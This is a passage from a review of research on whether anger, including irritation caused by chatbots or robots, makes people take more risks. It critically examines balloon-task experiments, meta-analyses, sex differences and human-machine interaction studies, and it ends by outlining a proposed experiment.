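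Participants rated how often they felt or acted angry on a scale from 1 to 4. They also rated their chances of experiencing 23 events, compared with other people of their age and gender, from −4 (much less likely) to 4 (much more likely). The researchers reversed the ratings for bad events so that a higher score always meant more optimism. For the disease problem, they multiplied the number of lives by 1,000 because 600 deaths might not seem like many after COVID-19. Participants rated their preference from 1 (the certain option) to 6 (the gamble).

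The table shows two measures of how anger was related to these ratings. The first is the simple correlation. The second is the change in the rating for each extra point of anger, among people with the same levels of fear and happiness.

| Judgement | Correlation with anger | Change per point of anger (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism about all events | −0.15 | +0.22 (0.10 to 0.34) |
| Optimism about good events | 0.06 | +0.68 (0.48 to 0.88) |
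| Optimism about bad events | −0.28 | −0.20 (−0.37 to −0.03) |
| Optimism about ambiguous events | −0.05 | +0.51 (0.34 to 0.68) |
| Optimism about unambiguous events | −0.19 | +0.10 (−0.03 to 0.22) |
| Preference for the gamble | 0.10 | +0.42 (0.22 to 0.62) |

Angrier people were slightly less optimistic overall. Anger was associated with more optimism only after the researchers adjusted for fear and happiness, because angry people also tended to be more fearful and less happy. The adjustment is the right way to isolate anger, but a real user may feel other emotions at the same time. If an infuriating reply also makes someone anxious, the anxiety could cancel out any optimism that comes from the anger.

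Estimates of bad events matter most for harm, because someone who underestimates the chance of a car accident may drive carelessly. Contrary to the theory, angrier people thought they were more likely to suffer bad events, even after the adjustment. This result fits the view that all bad moods have similar effects.

Angrier people therefore rated both good and bad events as more likely to happen to them. They may expect more eventful lives, but careless answering could produce the same pattern. The average participant scored only 1.61 for anger and thought both good and bad events less likely for themselves than for others, so someone who clicked at random would tend to score higher on all three measures. The main analysis included people who had failed attention checks, though Lu and colleagues also report results without them in a supplement.

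The support from ambiguous events is also less clear than it looks, because the apparent effect of ambiguity could come largely from angry people's optimism about good events. When participants themselves rated how certain and controllable the events were, six of the seven that came out as ambiguous were good, such as getting a job offer or marrying someone wealthy. Most of the unambiguous events were bad.

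The published summary reports no support for the theory on risk preference, and fear did not predict avoiding the gamble. Anger did predict preferring it, but the simple correlation between anger and gambling was only 0.10, below the 0.12 that Lu and colleagues had chosen as the smallest correlation worth detecting.

### How large an effect to expect

Fear is a useful comparison because researchers have studied its effects on risk more often than anger's. In *The influence of fear on risk taking*, Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020) combined 136 results on incidental fear and anxiety from 68 samples, with 9,544 participants. On average, more fearful people took fewer risks or judged risks to be greater, with a correlation of 0.22, equivalent to a d of about 0.45 for two groups of equal size.

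The effect was weaker when researchers had evoked the fear themselves, with an average correlation of about 0.15 (a d of about 0.30). The average correlation was about 0.33 in studies of people with clinical anxiety. Individual results ranged from −0.52 to 0.84, and in a few studies fear went with significantly more risk-taking. Effects on choices and on judgements of risk were about the same size.

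Even for fear, then, researchers who evoke the emotion in an experiment should expect a fairly small effect. If anger has an effect of the same size in the opposite direction, they would need about 175 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A real chatbot could have an even smaller effect, because most people in the experiment on blunt advice were barely angry.

Weaker emotions don't necessarily have weaker effects, though. Across 53 results, Wake and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much more fear one group felt than another and how much the groups differed on risk. Mild irritation might therefore be enough to change a judgement. Some of the differences may also have come from something other than the fear, such as what the frightening films or memories brought to mind.

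Their analysis also contains weak evidence against the idea that anger and fear have opposite effects. Most experiments compared frightened people with people in a neutral state, but some compared them with angry people. If anger makes people bolder, the gap between fear and anger should be larger than the gap between fear and neutrality. It was smaller, with an average correlation of 0.13 for fear and anger and 0.25 for fear and neutrality. The evidence is weak because this difference was not significant and the experiments differed in other ways.

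### Anger about the decision itself

So far, the user's anger has been unrelated to the later decision. But people often ask a chatbot for advice and then decide whether to take it. If the advice angers them, that anger is integral to the decision, because it is about the thing they are deciding on.

In *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions*, Ferrer and Ellis (2021) used a preregistered analysis of eight experiments with 5,336 participants to test whether the distinction matters. They kept the emotion the same and varied the question that followed. In an invented example, people read an infuriating story about a company selling contaminated food. A question about their risk of food poisoning would match the cause of their anger, while a question about their risk of a car accident would not.

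Anger from an unrelated source (incidental anger) lowered people's estimates of risk, as the appraisal-tendency framework predicts, but anger about the decision itself (integral anger) raised them. Even when both kinds of emotion had effects in the same direction, the effect of integral emotions was larger. Researchers therefore can't assume that anger at a chatbot will affect decisions about its advice in the same way as it affects unrelated decisions.

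It is still uncertain whether integral anger raises or lowers people's estimates of risk. In the survey experiment after 11 September, anger about the attacks lowered people's estimates of the risk of terrorism, the opposite of what Ferrer and Ellis found. The cause of the anger or the unusual circumstances of the survey may explain the difference.

Suppose a chatbot bluntly tells a user with high blood pressure to stop eating salty food, and the user gets angry. If incidental anger makes unrelated risks seem smaller, the user may underestimate the danger of overtaking a lorry on the drive home. The decision about salt is more complicated, because the user is angry at the chatbot and not at the disease. If integral anger makes its target seem riskier, the user may think it's dangerous to trust the chatbot. Heart disease didn't cause the anger, so its risk may seem smaller. Both changes would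 encourage the user to ignore good advice. If the chatbot had instead recommended putting all of the user's savings into one stock, distrust would protect the user.

The user might also reject the advice out of defiance, without judging the risk any differently, like the participant in the blunt-advice experiment who wanted to stay up watching television. A bad choice made in defiance still counts as a harmful emotional effect under the working definition if a gentler reply with the same advice would have prevented it.

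## Whether people made angry take more risks

Some researchers have made people angry and then observed their choices, which is a more direct test of how anger affects behaviour than a questionnaire. None of these experiments used a chatbot. Most provoked anger with a memory, a film clip or a rigged game, then offered an unrelated gamble.

### The balloon task

The most detailed evidence comes from the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART), which the psychologist Carl Lejuez and colleagues introduced in 2002. Participants pump up a balloon on a computer screen. In the version Ferrer and colleagues used in *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking*, each pump added five cents to the balloon's earnings. Participants could bank the money at any point and move on to the next balloon, but if the balloon burst first, they lost the money from it.

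No balloon could survive 64 pumps. The chance of a burst was 1 in 64 on the first pump, 1 in 63 on the second and so on, which makes a burst equally likely at every pump from the 1st to the 64th. Someone who plans to stop after n pumps therefore keeps the money with probability (64 − n)/64, and on average earns

5 cents × n × (64 − n) / 64

That comes to 42 cents for 10 pumps, 69 cents for 20, 80 cents for 32 and 55 cents for 50, so the best plan is to stop at 32. The experimenters didn't tell participants the odds, so they had to learn from experience how far they could go, as investors and drivers usually do.

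Most people stop pumping too early to maximize their expected earnings. In Ferrer and colleagues' three experiments, people averaged between 18 and 23 pumps on the balloons that didn't burst. At that level, another pump raises expected earnings, so people who become a little bolder when angry should earn more.

### Three experiments with the balloon

In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two groups. One group wrote about something that had made them angry and then watched an infuriating film clip. The other wrote about their evening routine and then watched a clip about the Great Barrier Reef. Everyone then pumped 15 balloons for real money. The researchers scored risk-taking by combining the average number of pumps with total earnings.

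The first experiment, with 106 students, also had a group who wrote about something sad and watched a sad clip. Sad and neutral people took about the same amount of risk, so the researchers combined them and compared them with the angry group, which took more risk. The published effect size is d = 0.31, but the other published figures (t = 2.56, with 34 angry people and 72 others) imply a d of about 0.53.

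Even the corrected figure probably overstates how much anger changed people's behaviour. Among participants who gave their gender, the angry ones averaged 24.0 pumps per balloon and the others 22.2, a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations. The angry participants earned $10.30 and the others $8.46, but under the rules of the task, two extra pumps per balloon should bring in only about 40 cents more over 15 balloons. Most of the gap in earnings therefore came from luck or steadier pumping, which the combined score counted as risk-taking. However, Ferrer and colleagues report that analysing pumps and earnings separately gave generally the same pattern.

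The next two experiments, with 64 and 78 people, found no overall difference between angry and neutral participants (d = 0.13 and 0.16). When the researchers pooled all three experiments, comparing angry people only with neutral ones, the average effect was d = 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to 0.65. Given that range, anger could have made people take considerably more risks, slightly fewer, or had no effect.

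The first experiment shows that sadness and anger may have different effects, which counts against the view that all bad moods act alike. But it can't show that anger works by making people feel certain and in control, as the appraisal-tendency framework predicts. Sadness is usually low in arousal and anger is high, so arousal alone could explain the difference.

### Men and women

Ferrer and colleagues also predicted that anger would affect men more than women. The table shows how much more risk angry people took than neutral people of the same sex. The effect sizes in the first row are calculated from the published group averages.

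| Experiment | Men (angry, neutral) | Effect on men | Women (angry, neutral) | Effect on women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20, 18 | 0.38 | 10, 11 | 0.59 |
| Second | 14, 11 | 0.48 | 12, 18 | −0.80 |
| Third | 24, 14 | 0.75 | 16, 22 | −0.33 |
| Pooled, with 95% interval | 58, 43 | 0.54 (0.13 to 0.94) | 38, 51 | −0.21 (−0.93 to 0.52) |

Angry men took more risks than neutral men in all three experiments, though the difference was significant only in the third. Results for women ranged from a medium increase in risk-taking to a large decrease, and the interval around their pooled estimate is too wide to rule out much. The difference between the sexes was only just significant (p = 0.042).

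The third experiment is harder to interpret because its neutral men were unusually cautious. They averaged 14.5 pumps, compared with 23.0 and 20.7 for neutral men in the first two experiments. The angry men in the third experiment averaged 19.7, about the same as the neutral women (19.4). The low average among the 14 neutral men could account for much of the effect. The experiment also lost 15 of its 94 participants to computer faults.

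Men did not report more anger than women after the writing and the film, so stronger anger can't explain the difference. Ferrer and colleagues suggest that angry women may feel less in control than angry men, or that evolution made fighting back more dangerous for women. Their experiments tested neither idea. They cite earlier support for the pattern from a 2004 experiment by Daniel Fessler and colleagues, in which anger made men, but not women, more likely to gamble for money.

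Other emotions may produce the same difference between the sexes. Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2025), in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, showed 186 students either a frightening film clip, old news reports about "mad cow disease" or a neutral clip, then measured how much they valued lottery tickets that could win them £12. Both upsetting clips affected only men's valuations. The news reports caused a mixture of fear, sadness, disgust and anger, and the researchers found no reliable link between any one of these feelings and the valuations. Ferrer and colleagues also cite experiments in which stress led to riskier choices in men than in women on the balloon task. If fear, stress and anger all affect men more, the cause may be something these states share, such as arousal.

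There is some evidence that anger makes young men take more risks, but almost none about older men, since nearly all of Ferrer and colleagues' participants were in their late teens or twenties. Developers can't assume that women are unaffected either. A chatbot study would need to recruit enough of both sexes to estimate each effect separately. Detecting an effect of d = 0.54 with 80% probability takes about 55 people per group, so with two groups for each sex, the study would need about 110 men and 110 women.

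### When taking more risk pays

In the third experiment, the angry men earned an average of $9.11 and the neutral men $6.96. If anger caused that difference, it helped the angry men earn more. It wouldn't count as a harmful emotional effect under the working definition, because pumping 20 times instead of 15 wasn't a bad choice.

Ferrer and colleagues point out that the result would reverse in a task that rewarded caution. Experimenters could easily build one. If no balloon could survive 20 pumps, the best plan would be to stop at 10, which earns 25 cents on average, while going on to 15 would earn only 19 cents. This could show whether angry people keep taking risks when it costs them money. They might not, since participants learn from each burst. Anger would be much more worrying if it stopped people learning from their losses than if it made them bolder only when boldness earned them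 more.

Many other experiments offer a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with the same average payoff. Choosing the gamble costs people nothing on average, so the results show only whether anger changes their taste for risk.

### Anger compared with a calmer state

Software that stops responding correctly to its user's input resembles an infuriating chatbot more closely than a film clip does. In *The effects of subjective loss of control on risk-taking behavior* (Beisswingert, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), students played a computer game in which they predicted where a dot would appear next on a circle and earned more money for more accurate predictions. For half the students, the game gradually stopped placing their predictions where they had clicked, and by the last round the position could be off by up to 90 degrees.

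The students then played a gambling game in which they picked sectors of another circle. Each safe sector paid a small sum, but one or two sectors hid a "devil" that wiped out the round's winnings. The students knew how many devils there were but not where they were.

| Sample | Anger after the faulty game (0 to 4) | Anger after the normal game | Sectors picked after the faulty game | Sectors picked after the normal game |
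|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 84 students | 2.23 | 0.80 | 44% | 40% |
| China, 125 students | 1.22 | 0.32 | 38% | 35% |

The faulty game clearly made people angry in both countries. Its effect on gambling was small, about one extra sector per round in Germany, and was not statistically significant in either sample. The published p-value for Germany, 0.053, comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.10. The paper lists the Chinese effect size as 0.037, but its other figures imply about 0.2.

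Beisswingert and colleagues nevertheless concluded that anger explained why losing control led to more risk-taking. They used a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another occurs through a third. It multiplies the effect of the faulty game on anger by the relationship between anger and gambling. The result was significant in both countries. But students were randomly assigned to the faulty game, not to anger, so the relationship between anger and gambling is a correlation, and angrier students may have gambled more for other reasons. The faulty game probably also cost them money, and some may have gambled to win it back.

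*Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking in the gain frame* (Habib, Cassotti and colleagues, 2015) used a much weaker provocation. In each round, students received an imaginary sum, such as €50. They then saw a photograph of an angry or frightened face for three seconds, or no face, and chose between keeping part of the money and gambling the whole amount. Half the test choices described the safe option as an amount kept ("keep €20"), and the other half described the same outcome as an amount lost ("lose €30").

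When the safe option was described as a gain, the 22 students who saw angry faces gambled 50% of the time, compared with 36% for the 21 who saw no faces (d = 0.67) and 25% for those who saw frightened faces. When it was described as a loss, the three groups did not differ significantly. People normally gamble more to avoid a loss than to secure a gain, and the angry faces seem to have removed that difference by making people more willing to gamble when the safe option was described as a gain.

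Angry and frightened faces had opposite effects, which is good support for the theory because simply seeing a face can't explain the difference. But seeing an angry face isn't the same as being angry. In a separate check, students who looked at the faces reported that their own anger rose from 2 to 3 on a 10-point scale. There was also no real money at stake.

A driving study found a much larger change, though its design makes the cause hard to identify. In *Angry Drivers Take Risky Decisions*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019) asked 24 American students to imagine approaching a traffic light that had just turned yellow and to decide within three seconds whether to stop or go. In one version, stopping meant an even chance of losing 15 seconds or saving 10. Going meant a 90% chance of saving 10 seconds and a 10% chance of losing 115 for running a red light. Both choices lost two and a half seconds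 on average, and the students could see the odds.

After 100 such choices, the students took a break and played 20 rounds of a rigged gambling game that they always lost. Their average anger rose from 1.96 to 4.88 on a scale from 1 to 7. They chose the risky option in 35% of the last 20 decisions before the game and 55% of the first 20 after it. The researchers had expected angry drivers to become more cautious when they could see the risk, so their expectations probably didn't produce the result.

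Every student went through the same sequence, and there was no control group. Risky choices had been getting rarer throughout the first half, and a break alone might have interrupted that trend. Twenty losses in a row might also have persuaded the students that caution was pointless. Li and colleagues left out four people who hadn't become angry enough, so the results describe only those who did. The abstract reports an overall effect of anger on decisions, but the full analysis found no significant difference between the 100 choices before the provocation and the 100 after it. The trend from one set of 20 choices to the next did change significantly.

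### Anger compared with guilt or fear

Several experiments compared anger with another emotion and had no neutral group, so they can't show that anger raised risk-taking.

In *Guilt emotion and decision-making under uncertainty* (Gangemi, Rizzotto and colleagues, 2025), 176 Italian students wrote about an event that had made them feel either guilty or angry. They then imagined coming home to a €1,200 speeding fine. They could pay €800 immediately or appeal, with a one-in-three chance of paying nothing and a two-in-three chance of paying the full amount. As in the angry-faces study, some read about what they would save and others about what they would pay.

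| Emotion | Chose to appeal, described as savings | Chose to appeal, described as payments |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 60% (24 of 40) | 80% (32 of 40) |
| Guilt | 25% (12 of 48) | 19% (9 of 48) |

The gap between the emotions is very large, but guilt could have produced much of it. The researchers think that guilty people paid the fine because they felt they deserved it. They also note that in earlier studies of choices like this, with no emotion involved, 70 to 80% of people gambled when the options described losses. The 80% of angry students who did so is therefore about what one would expect from anyone. When the options described savings, 60% of angry students gambled, which is higher than usual and fits the result with angry faces, although the earlier studies used different problems. An appeal is also a way of fighting back, so an angry person might choose it without being more willing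 to take risks.

Comparing anger with fear poses the same difficulty as comparing it with guilt. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk Preference Reversals* (She, Eimontaite and colleagues, 2017), 160 Chinese students watched either a news clip about child abuse in a nursery or a trailer for a horror film, then made choices that affected their pay. Angry students preferred the riskier option, while frightened students preferred the safer one. Fear tends to make people cautious, so the two groups could have differed even if anger had no effect.

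The kind of risk may also matter. Tamar Kugler, Terry Connolly and Lisa Ordóñez found that angry people took more risks than frightened people when the outcome depended on a lottery, but fewer when it depended on whether another person would cooperate. Someone angry at a company's chatbot might therefore be more willing than a frightened user to buy a volatile stock, but less willing to trust a financial adviser.

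Anger that comes from the gamble itself is even harder to interpret. In *Anger, agency, risk and action*, White, Gonsalves and colleagues (2023) had 39 healthy volunteers do a version of the balloon task. Those who reported more unpleasant, activated feelings from the task also took more risks. The researchers argue that a kind of anger drives people towards risky rewards. But they didn't assign volunteers to be angry or calm, so the result is only a correlation. The risk-taking may have caused the feelings, since people who pump more also burst more balloons, which is annoying.

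### What larger samples show

All of these experiments were small. A review of 28 experiments, *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty*, found that different emotions had different effects on risky decisions, partly as the appraisal-tendency framework predicts. Neither the use of real money nor the wording of the options explained why results varied between experiments. The finding about money is mildly encouraging for studies that use imaginary money, although the reviewers suggest that small samples may have hidden real differences.

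The largest single test contradicts the theory. *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) reports an online experiment with 7,000 people. The researchers had planned the analysis in detail beforehand. Film clips made people feel calm; happy; afraid and anxious; sad; or a mixture of sad, angry and disgusted. A control group did a paid risk task without watching anything, and another group only rated the clips. The clips had large effects on the emotions they were meant to evoke, but no significant effect on risk-taking.

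If the groups were about equal, each had roughly 1,000 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.13. The study is weaker evidence about anger than about the other emotions because it didn't test anger alone. Disgust or sadness might have made people more cautious and cancelled out any effect of anger. But such cancelling can't explain why fear had no effect, and earlier experiments gave stronger evidence for an effect of fear than for an effect of anger. If strong fear from a film doesn't change how people gamble, there is less reason to expect that anger from a film does.

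Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano, with more than 1,900 participants, also found that provoking emotions had no systematic effect on risk preferences. However, people who felt better took more risks, whichever clip or task they had been given. On that evidence, an unpleasant chat would make a user slightly more cautious, if it had any effect.

These results concern money. They leave open whether anger changes behaviour that is risky in a different sense, such as drinking or smoking.

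### Drinking, smoking and eating

*The Role of Incidental Affective States in Appetitive Risk Behavior* (Ferrer, Taber and colleagues, 2020) combined 91 experiments on behaviour that is pleasant now and unhealthy later, including drinking, smoking, eating fattening food and risky sex. Each experiment evoked a feeling unrelated to the behaviour and compared it with a neutral state. Many measured real consumption, for example by weighing how much people ate, which solves one problem with the gambling studies.

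| Feeling | Number of results | Average effect on behaviour, d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All negative feelings | 120 | 0.29 | 0.13 to 0.45 |
| Stress | 43 | 0.48 | 0.15 to 0.80 |
| General bad mood | 26 | 0.30 | 0.04 to 0.57 |
| Sadness | 33 | 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.25 |
| Anger | 6 | 0.29 | 0.00 to 0.58 |

Negative feelings in general led people to eat, drink or smoke more. The estimated effect of anger is the same size, but it comes from only six results and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Those results varied about as much as chance alone would produce, so their average is a reasonable first guess.

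This increase probably has little to do with feeling certain and in control, because stress had a larger effect than anger, and people under stress don't usually feel in control. Upset people may want a drink or a biscuit to feel better, or may find it harder to resist one. Eating a biscuit also isn't risk-taking in the sense of choosing a more variable outcome. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence that upsetting people can lead to unhealthy behaviour than that anger makes them take more risks.

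The effect was larger by 0.61 among people the researchers classed as at risk, such as those who were dieting, had an eating disorder or drank to cope with stress. Many of them talk to chatbots about these problems. If a chatbot upsets a thousand users, a small group of them may suffer most of the harm.

Negative feelings also changed what people did, but not what they said they intended to do. The average effect on intentions was only 0.06, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.16. A chatbot study that asked angry users how much they planned to drink that evening could therefore miss an effect on how much they actually drank.

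### Irritation and anger

Bad chatbots more often leave people irritated than furious, so it matters how angry the participants in these experiments were. The table converts their ratings to a scale from 0 (the lowest possible answer) to 100 (the highest). The last two rows show the chatbot experiments by Ludlage and by Cox and colleagues for comparison.

| What provoked the anger | Average anger afterwards | Anger in the comparison | What happened to risk-taking |
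|---|---|---|---|
| Rigged gambling game, before the yellow-light task | 65 | 16 (same people earlier) | Rose at first, with no control group |
| Writing and a film, third balloon experiment | 62 | 8 | Rose in men only |
| Writing about an angering event, before the speeding fine | 62 | 38 (guilty people) | Higher than after guilt |
| Faulty computer game, Germany | 56 | 20 | Slightly higher, not significant |
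| Faulty computer game, China | 31 | 8 | Slightly higher, not significant |
| Rude chat with a known chatbot | 41 | 12 | Not measured |
| Blunt but correct advice from a chatbot | 24 | 12 | Not measured |

Most of the experiments on risk produced far more anger than blunt advice did, and some produced more than an openly rude chatbot did. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different words and scales to measure anger. Cox and colleagues' score, for example, averages anger with irritation and annoyance.

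Two experiments come close to testing irritation, but neither settles whether it makes people take more risks. The Chinese students with the faulty game were only mildly angry on average, and they did not gamble significantly more. That study asked people whether they felt "enraged", "angry" or "mad", so it would have missed most ordinary irritation. The angry faces raised students' anger by one point, and those students gambled more, but only when the options described gains.

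Across 91 experiments, Ferrer, Taber and colleagues found that weak negative feelings had almost no effect on eating, drinking and smoking. The effect rose steeply only in experiments that had evoked exceptionally strong feelings. If the same is true of anger and gambling, a mildly irritating chatbot would have almost no effect on users' gambling, and a developer trying to prevent that effect would only need to worry about replies that leave people furious. The researchers warn against reading much into the pattern because it depends on the few experiments with the strongest feelings. It also compares whole experiments, which differed in many other ways. Wake and colleagues' analysis of fear found no such relationship.

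A direct test would randomly assign people to a neutral, an irritating or an infuriating version of the same experience, check their ratings of both "irritated" and "angry", and then offer all of them the same choices. None of the experiments described here did this. Ferrer and colleagues' balloon experiments provide a partial substitute, because the writing and film made some people angrier than others. After the researchers accounted for each person's group, the size of the rise in anger did not predict how much risk that person took. But with so few people, they could easily have missed a real relationship.

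### From a game to a car or a bar

Even a reliable effect of anger on the balloon task would matter only if the task reflects how people take risks in everyday life. Ferrer and colleagues cite studies in which people who pumped the balloons more were also more likely to smoke, drink, use drugs, gamble or have risky sex, and in which people's scores were fairly stable from one session to another.

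Larger studies show that the balloon task is a poor guide to what any one person will do outside the laboratory. In 2017 Renato Frey and colleagues gave about 1,500 adults 39 measures of risk-taking, including the balloon task, other gambling games and questionnaires about everyday behaviour. People's scores on the games correlated only weakly with one another and with how often they said they took risks such as smoking or gambling. Questionnaires that asked people how willing they were to take risks agreed much better with those reports.

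Even a strong correlation between pumping and smoking wouldn't show that making people pump more makes them smoke more. People who pump more may smoke more because both reflect a lasting trait, such as impulsiveness. Anger could add two pumps to someone's average without changing that trait, and then there would be no reason to expect them to smoke more. Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether changing a person's score also changes their everyday behaviour. They think it plausible, mainly for people trying something for the first time, before habit or addiction develops.

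The evidence is better for some kinds of behaviour than others. Researchers can observe drinking and smoking directly in the laboratory, so they don't need the balloon task. Those experiments suggest that bad feelings in general have a small effect. Paid lotteries involve the same kind of decision as gambling, but the stakes are usually a few dollars provided by the experimenter, and the largest study found no effect. These results may not apply to someone betting their own rent money, who has more reason to stop and think and perhaps also more to be angry about.

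Driving differs most from what these tasks measure. An angry driver may follow too closely, brake late or fail to notice a cyclist, and none of these is a choice between two options with known odds. In the yellow-light study, a student who ran the light risked at most a 115-second penalty on a score.

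## From a conversation with a machine to later behaviour

No known study has tested whether a chatbot's reply can make people angry and thereby lead them to make an unrelated risky choice, but several studies of robots and chatbots have tested part of this sequence. Some found that a machine's words changed people's behaviour, though anger may have had little to do with the change.

### A robot that insults its opponent

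In *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*, Roth, Reig and colleagues had 40 people play 35 rounds of a game against Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot. In each round, the player picked one of eight gates on a tablet. Each gate showed a reward, a penalty and the chance that a guard stood behind it. The player received the reward if the gate was unguarded and the penalty if it was guarded.

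Pepper encouraged half the players and discouraged the others with remarks such as "I have to say you are a terrible player." The remarks did not depend on how well anyone was playing.

The researchers measured how reliably people picked the gates with the best average payoff. In their model, the probability of picking a gate worth U points on average is proportional to exp(λU). A λ of zero means players pick at random, and a higher λ means they choose better gates more often. λ was 0.58 for the encouraged players and 0.51 for the discouraged ones. If one gate was worth a point more than another, encouraged players were therefore 1.79 times as likely to pick the better gate as the worse one, compared with 1.66 times for discouraged players.

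The difference is small, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. Sixteen of the 20 discouraged players beat the robot, as did 15 of the 20 encouraged ones. Some participants also played a second session with Pepper's manner reversed. In their first session, the discouraged players had the higher λ (0.39 against 0.23), so differences between individuals could easily account for the overall result.

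Discouraged players ended the game in a less pleasant mood, but their arousal was not significantly different, which is a reason to doubt that they were angry, though Roth and colleagues didn't ask about anger. Eight discouraged players and four encouraged ones thought the robot was trying to distract them, so some may have played worse because they were listening to it. Worse play also doesn't show that players took more risks, and the groups gave similar weight to rewards, penalties and guards. Since the robot talked during the game, the experiment can't show whether its remarks affected later behaviour.

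### Machines that encourage or advise

A Pepper robot in another study had a clearer effect on risk-taking. In *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues gave 180 students, most of them women, a version of the balloon task with 30 balloons that could each take up to 128 pumps. Some students worked alone, and some sat beside a robot that only gave the instructions. For the rest, the robot also spoke whenever they burst a balloon or stopped before 50 pumps, asking, for example, "Why did you stop pumping?"

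The students the robot urged on typically pumped the balloons 23% more than those who worked alone. They burst 38% more balloons but still earned about 20% more. The published test for pumps overstates the certainty of its result because it assumes far less variation between people than is realistic. However, the difference in earnings was also significant on a more suitable test.

The robot's encouragement was sound advice. Expected earnings on these balloons rise until the 64th pump, so someone who stops before 50 would earn more on average by continuing. Hanoch and colleagues didn't measure emotions, but students rated the talking robot about as favourably as the quiet one, so there is no sign that it irritated them. The students probably took more risk because the robot urged them to.

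The robot also changed how students reacted to losing. After a burst, those who worked alone typically made 19% fewer pumps than they had on the balloon before it, while those the robot urged on did not cut back.

A chatbot had a similar effect in a master's dissertation from Lisbon, *AI and Decision-Making Under Risk* (Bagnari de Seabra, 2024). Participants chose how many of 64 cards to turn over. Each card earned 20 cents, but one hidden card wiped out the winnings. As in the balloon task, stopping halfway, at 32, earns the most on average. Half the participants could consult GPT-4o, which had instructions to ask about their attitude to risk and advise them accordingly.

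In the second of two rounds, people with the chatbot chose 28.4 cards on average, compared with 23.4 for people without it. The extra cards raised expected winnings from about €2.97 to €3.16. Only people without the chatbot became more cautious after losing the first round. Bagnari de Seabra suggests that people felt less responsible for a decision they shared with a machine, though the evidence for this was marginal. People with the chatbot may also have just followed good advice.

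The dissertation's results are less secure than those of a planned experiment with full data. Of the 301 people who started, only 145 finished with valid answers, and the analysis left out seven of those because they had chosen unusually many cards. If the chatbot made some people give up, the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

Neither experiment measured an emotion, so neither can show that emotion affected people's behaviour. They do show that a machine can change how much risk people take by talking about the risk itself. A test of whether anger affects a later choice therefore needs an assistant that never mentions that choice.

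### Anger expressed at a chatbot

Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, tested whether people's interactions with a chatbot carry over into their messages to other people. They recruited 200 American employees who supervised others and had them work with GPT-4o on a public statement about an unsafe toy, then on an ethical dilemma. They randomly assigned participants to express anger at the chatbot, blame it, praise it or stay neutral. Afterwards, everyone wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten a safety-critical testing step.

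The analysis covered 151 emails. To catch people who had an AI write theirs, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use "oblivious" and excluded the 19 emails that contained the word. Two raters who didn't know each writer's group scored the rest from 1 to 5.

| Rated quality of the email | After blaming ChatGPT | After praising ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 |
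| Hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 |

The paper reports no significant difference between the emails of people who had expressed anger and those of people who had stayed neutral, which is the most important comparison for judging whether anger carries over. The gap between the blame and praise groups could exist because criticising the chatbot made people harsher or because praising it made them kinder. Writing to a subordinate about a mistake is also very similar to telling a chatbot that its work is poor, so people may have reused the same phrases.

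The emotion in this experiment came from the researchers' instructions, not from GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't test whether a chatbot's words affect users' feelings. Bernays and colleagues also didn't ask whether participants felt angry, so the experiment can't establish that feelings affected their later behaviour.

### Annoying advisers and a real donation

Another experiment measured annoyance and a decision about real money. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, recruited 600 people and analysed the results of 572. About 420 of these entered a lottery for £97. Before the draw, each entrant decided how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. They discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or made it without advice.

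People who had talked to the chatbot pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that advice has no effect. The figures imply a 95% interval for the chatbot's effect that runs from about £10 less to £1 more than no advice.

Human advisers annoyed people more than the chatbot did (1.83 against 1.34, where 1 meant strong disagreement that the adviser was annoying). Donations didn't differ significantly between the two groups, but even the human advisers caused little annoyance. People were also reacting to advice about the donation itself, so any annoyance was integral to the decision, and giving to charity isn't a risk. Maier and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of advice had similar results because human and AI advisers who named an amount recommended almost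 the same one, about £36.

### Voices in the car

Driving experiments come closest to observing a machine's words, a driver's feelings and risky behaviour together. In *Emotion regulation for frustrating driving contexts* (2011), 36 people drove a simulated course with long red lights and cars that cut in. After each frustrating event, one group heard a voice describe the event more favourably, a second heard it point out the other road users' bad behaviour, and a third heard nothing. The first group drove better and reported less negative emotion than the other two.

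That result needs repeating because each group had only about 12 people. The voice might also have improved people's driving by making them think about the road, regardless of how they felt. Harris (2011), in *Emotion regulation for drivers*, compared reinterpreting events with suppressing the emotion in a study of 112 people. The choice of method strongly affected drivers' attitudes but had little effect on their driving. A technique that changes how people feel about a drive may therefore not change how they drive very much.

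In both experiments, the frustration came from the drive itself. Anger at a chatbot would have to spread to something unrelated, and there is some reason to doubt that it often does. The University of Groningen's *Not personality, but context determines how people respond to frustration* (2025) summarises doctoral research by Maximilian Agostini, who found that frustrated people tend to direct their behaviour at the blocked goal and whatever is blocking it. If a chatbot refuses a customer a refund, the customer may put all their energy into getting the money back.

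### The missing experiment

An experiment on the whole chain could work as follows:

1. Participants claim a small bonus through a confusing form, with help from an assistant. Chance decides whether they get a neutral assistant or an irritating one that is curt and lectures them about reading instructions. Both give the same correct information in the same number of replies, and everyone gets the bonus.
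2. A random half of each group then rate how angry, irritated, anxious, sad and in control they feel, and say what they are angry about. The other half go straight to the next step.
3. Everyone does a balloon task for real money, which the researchers present as a separate study.
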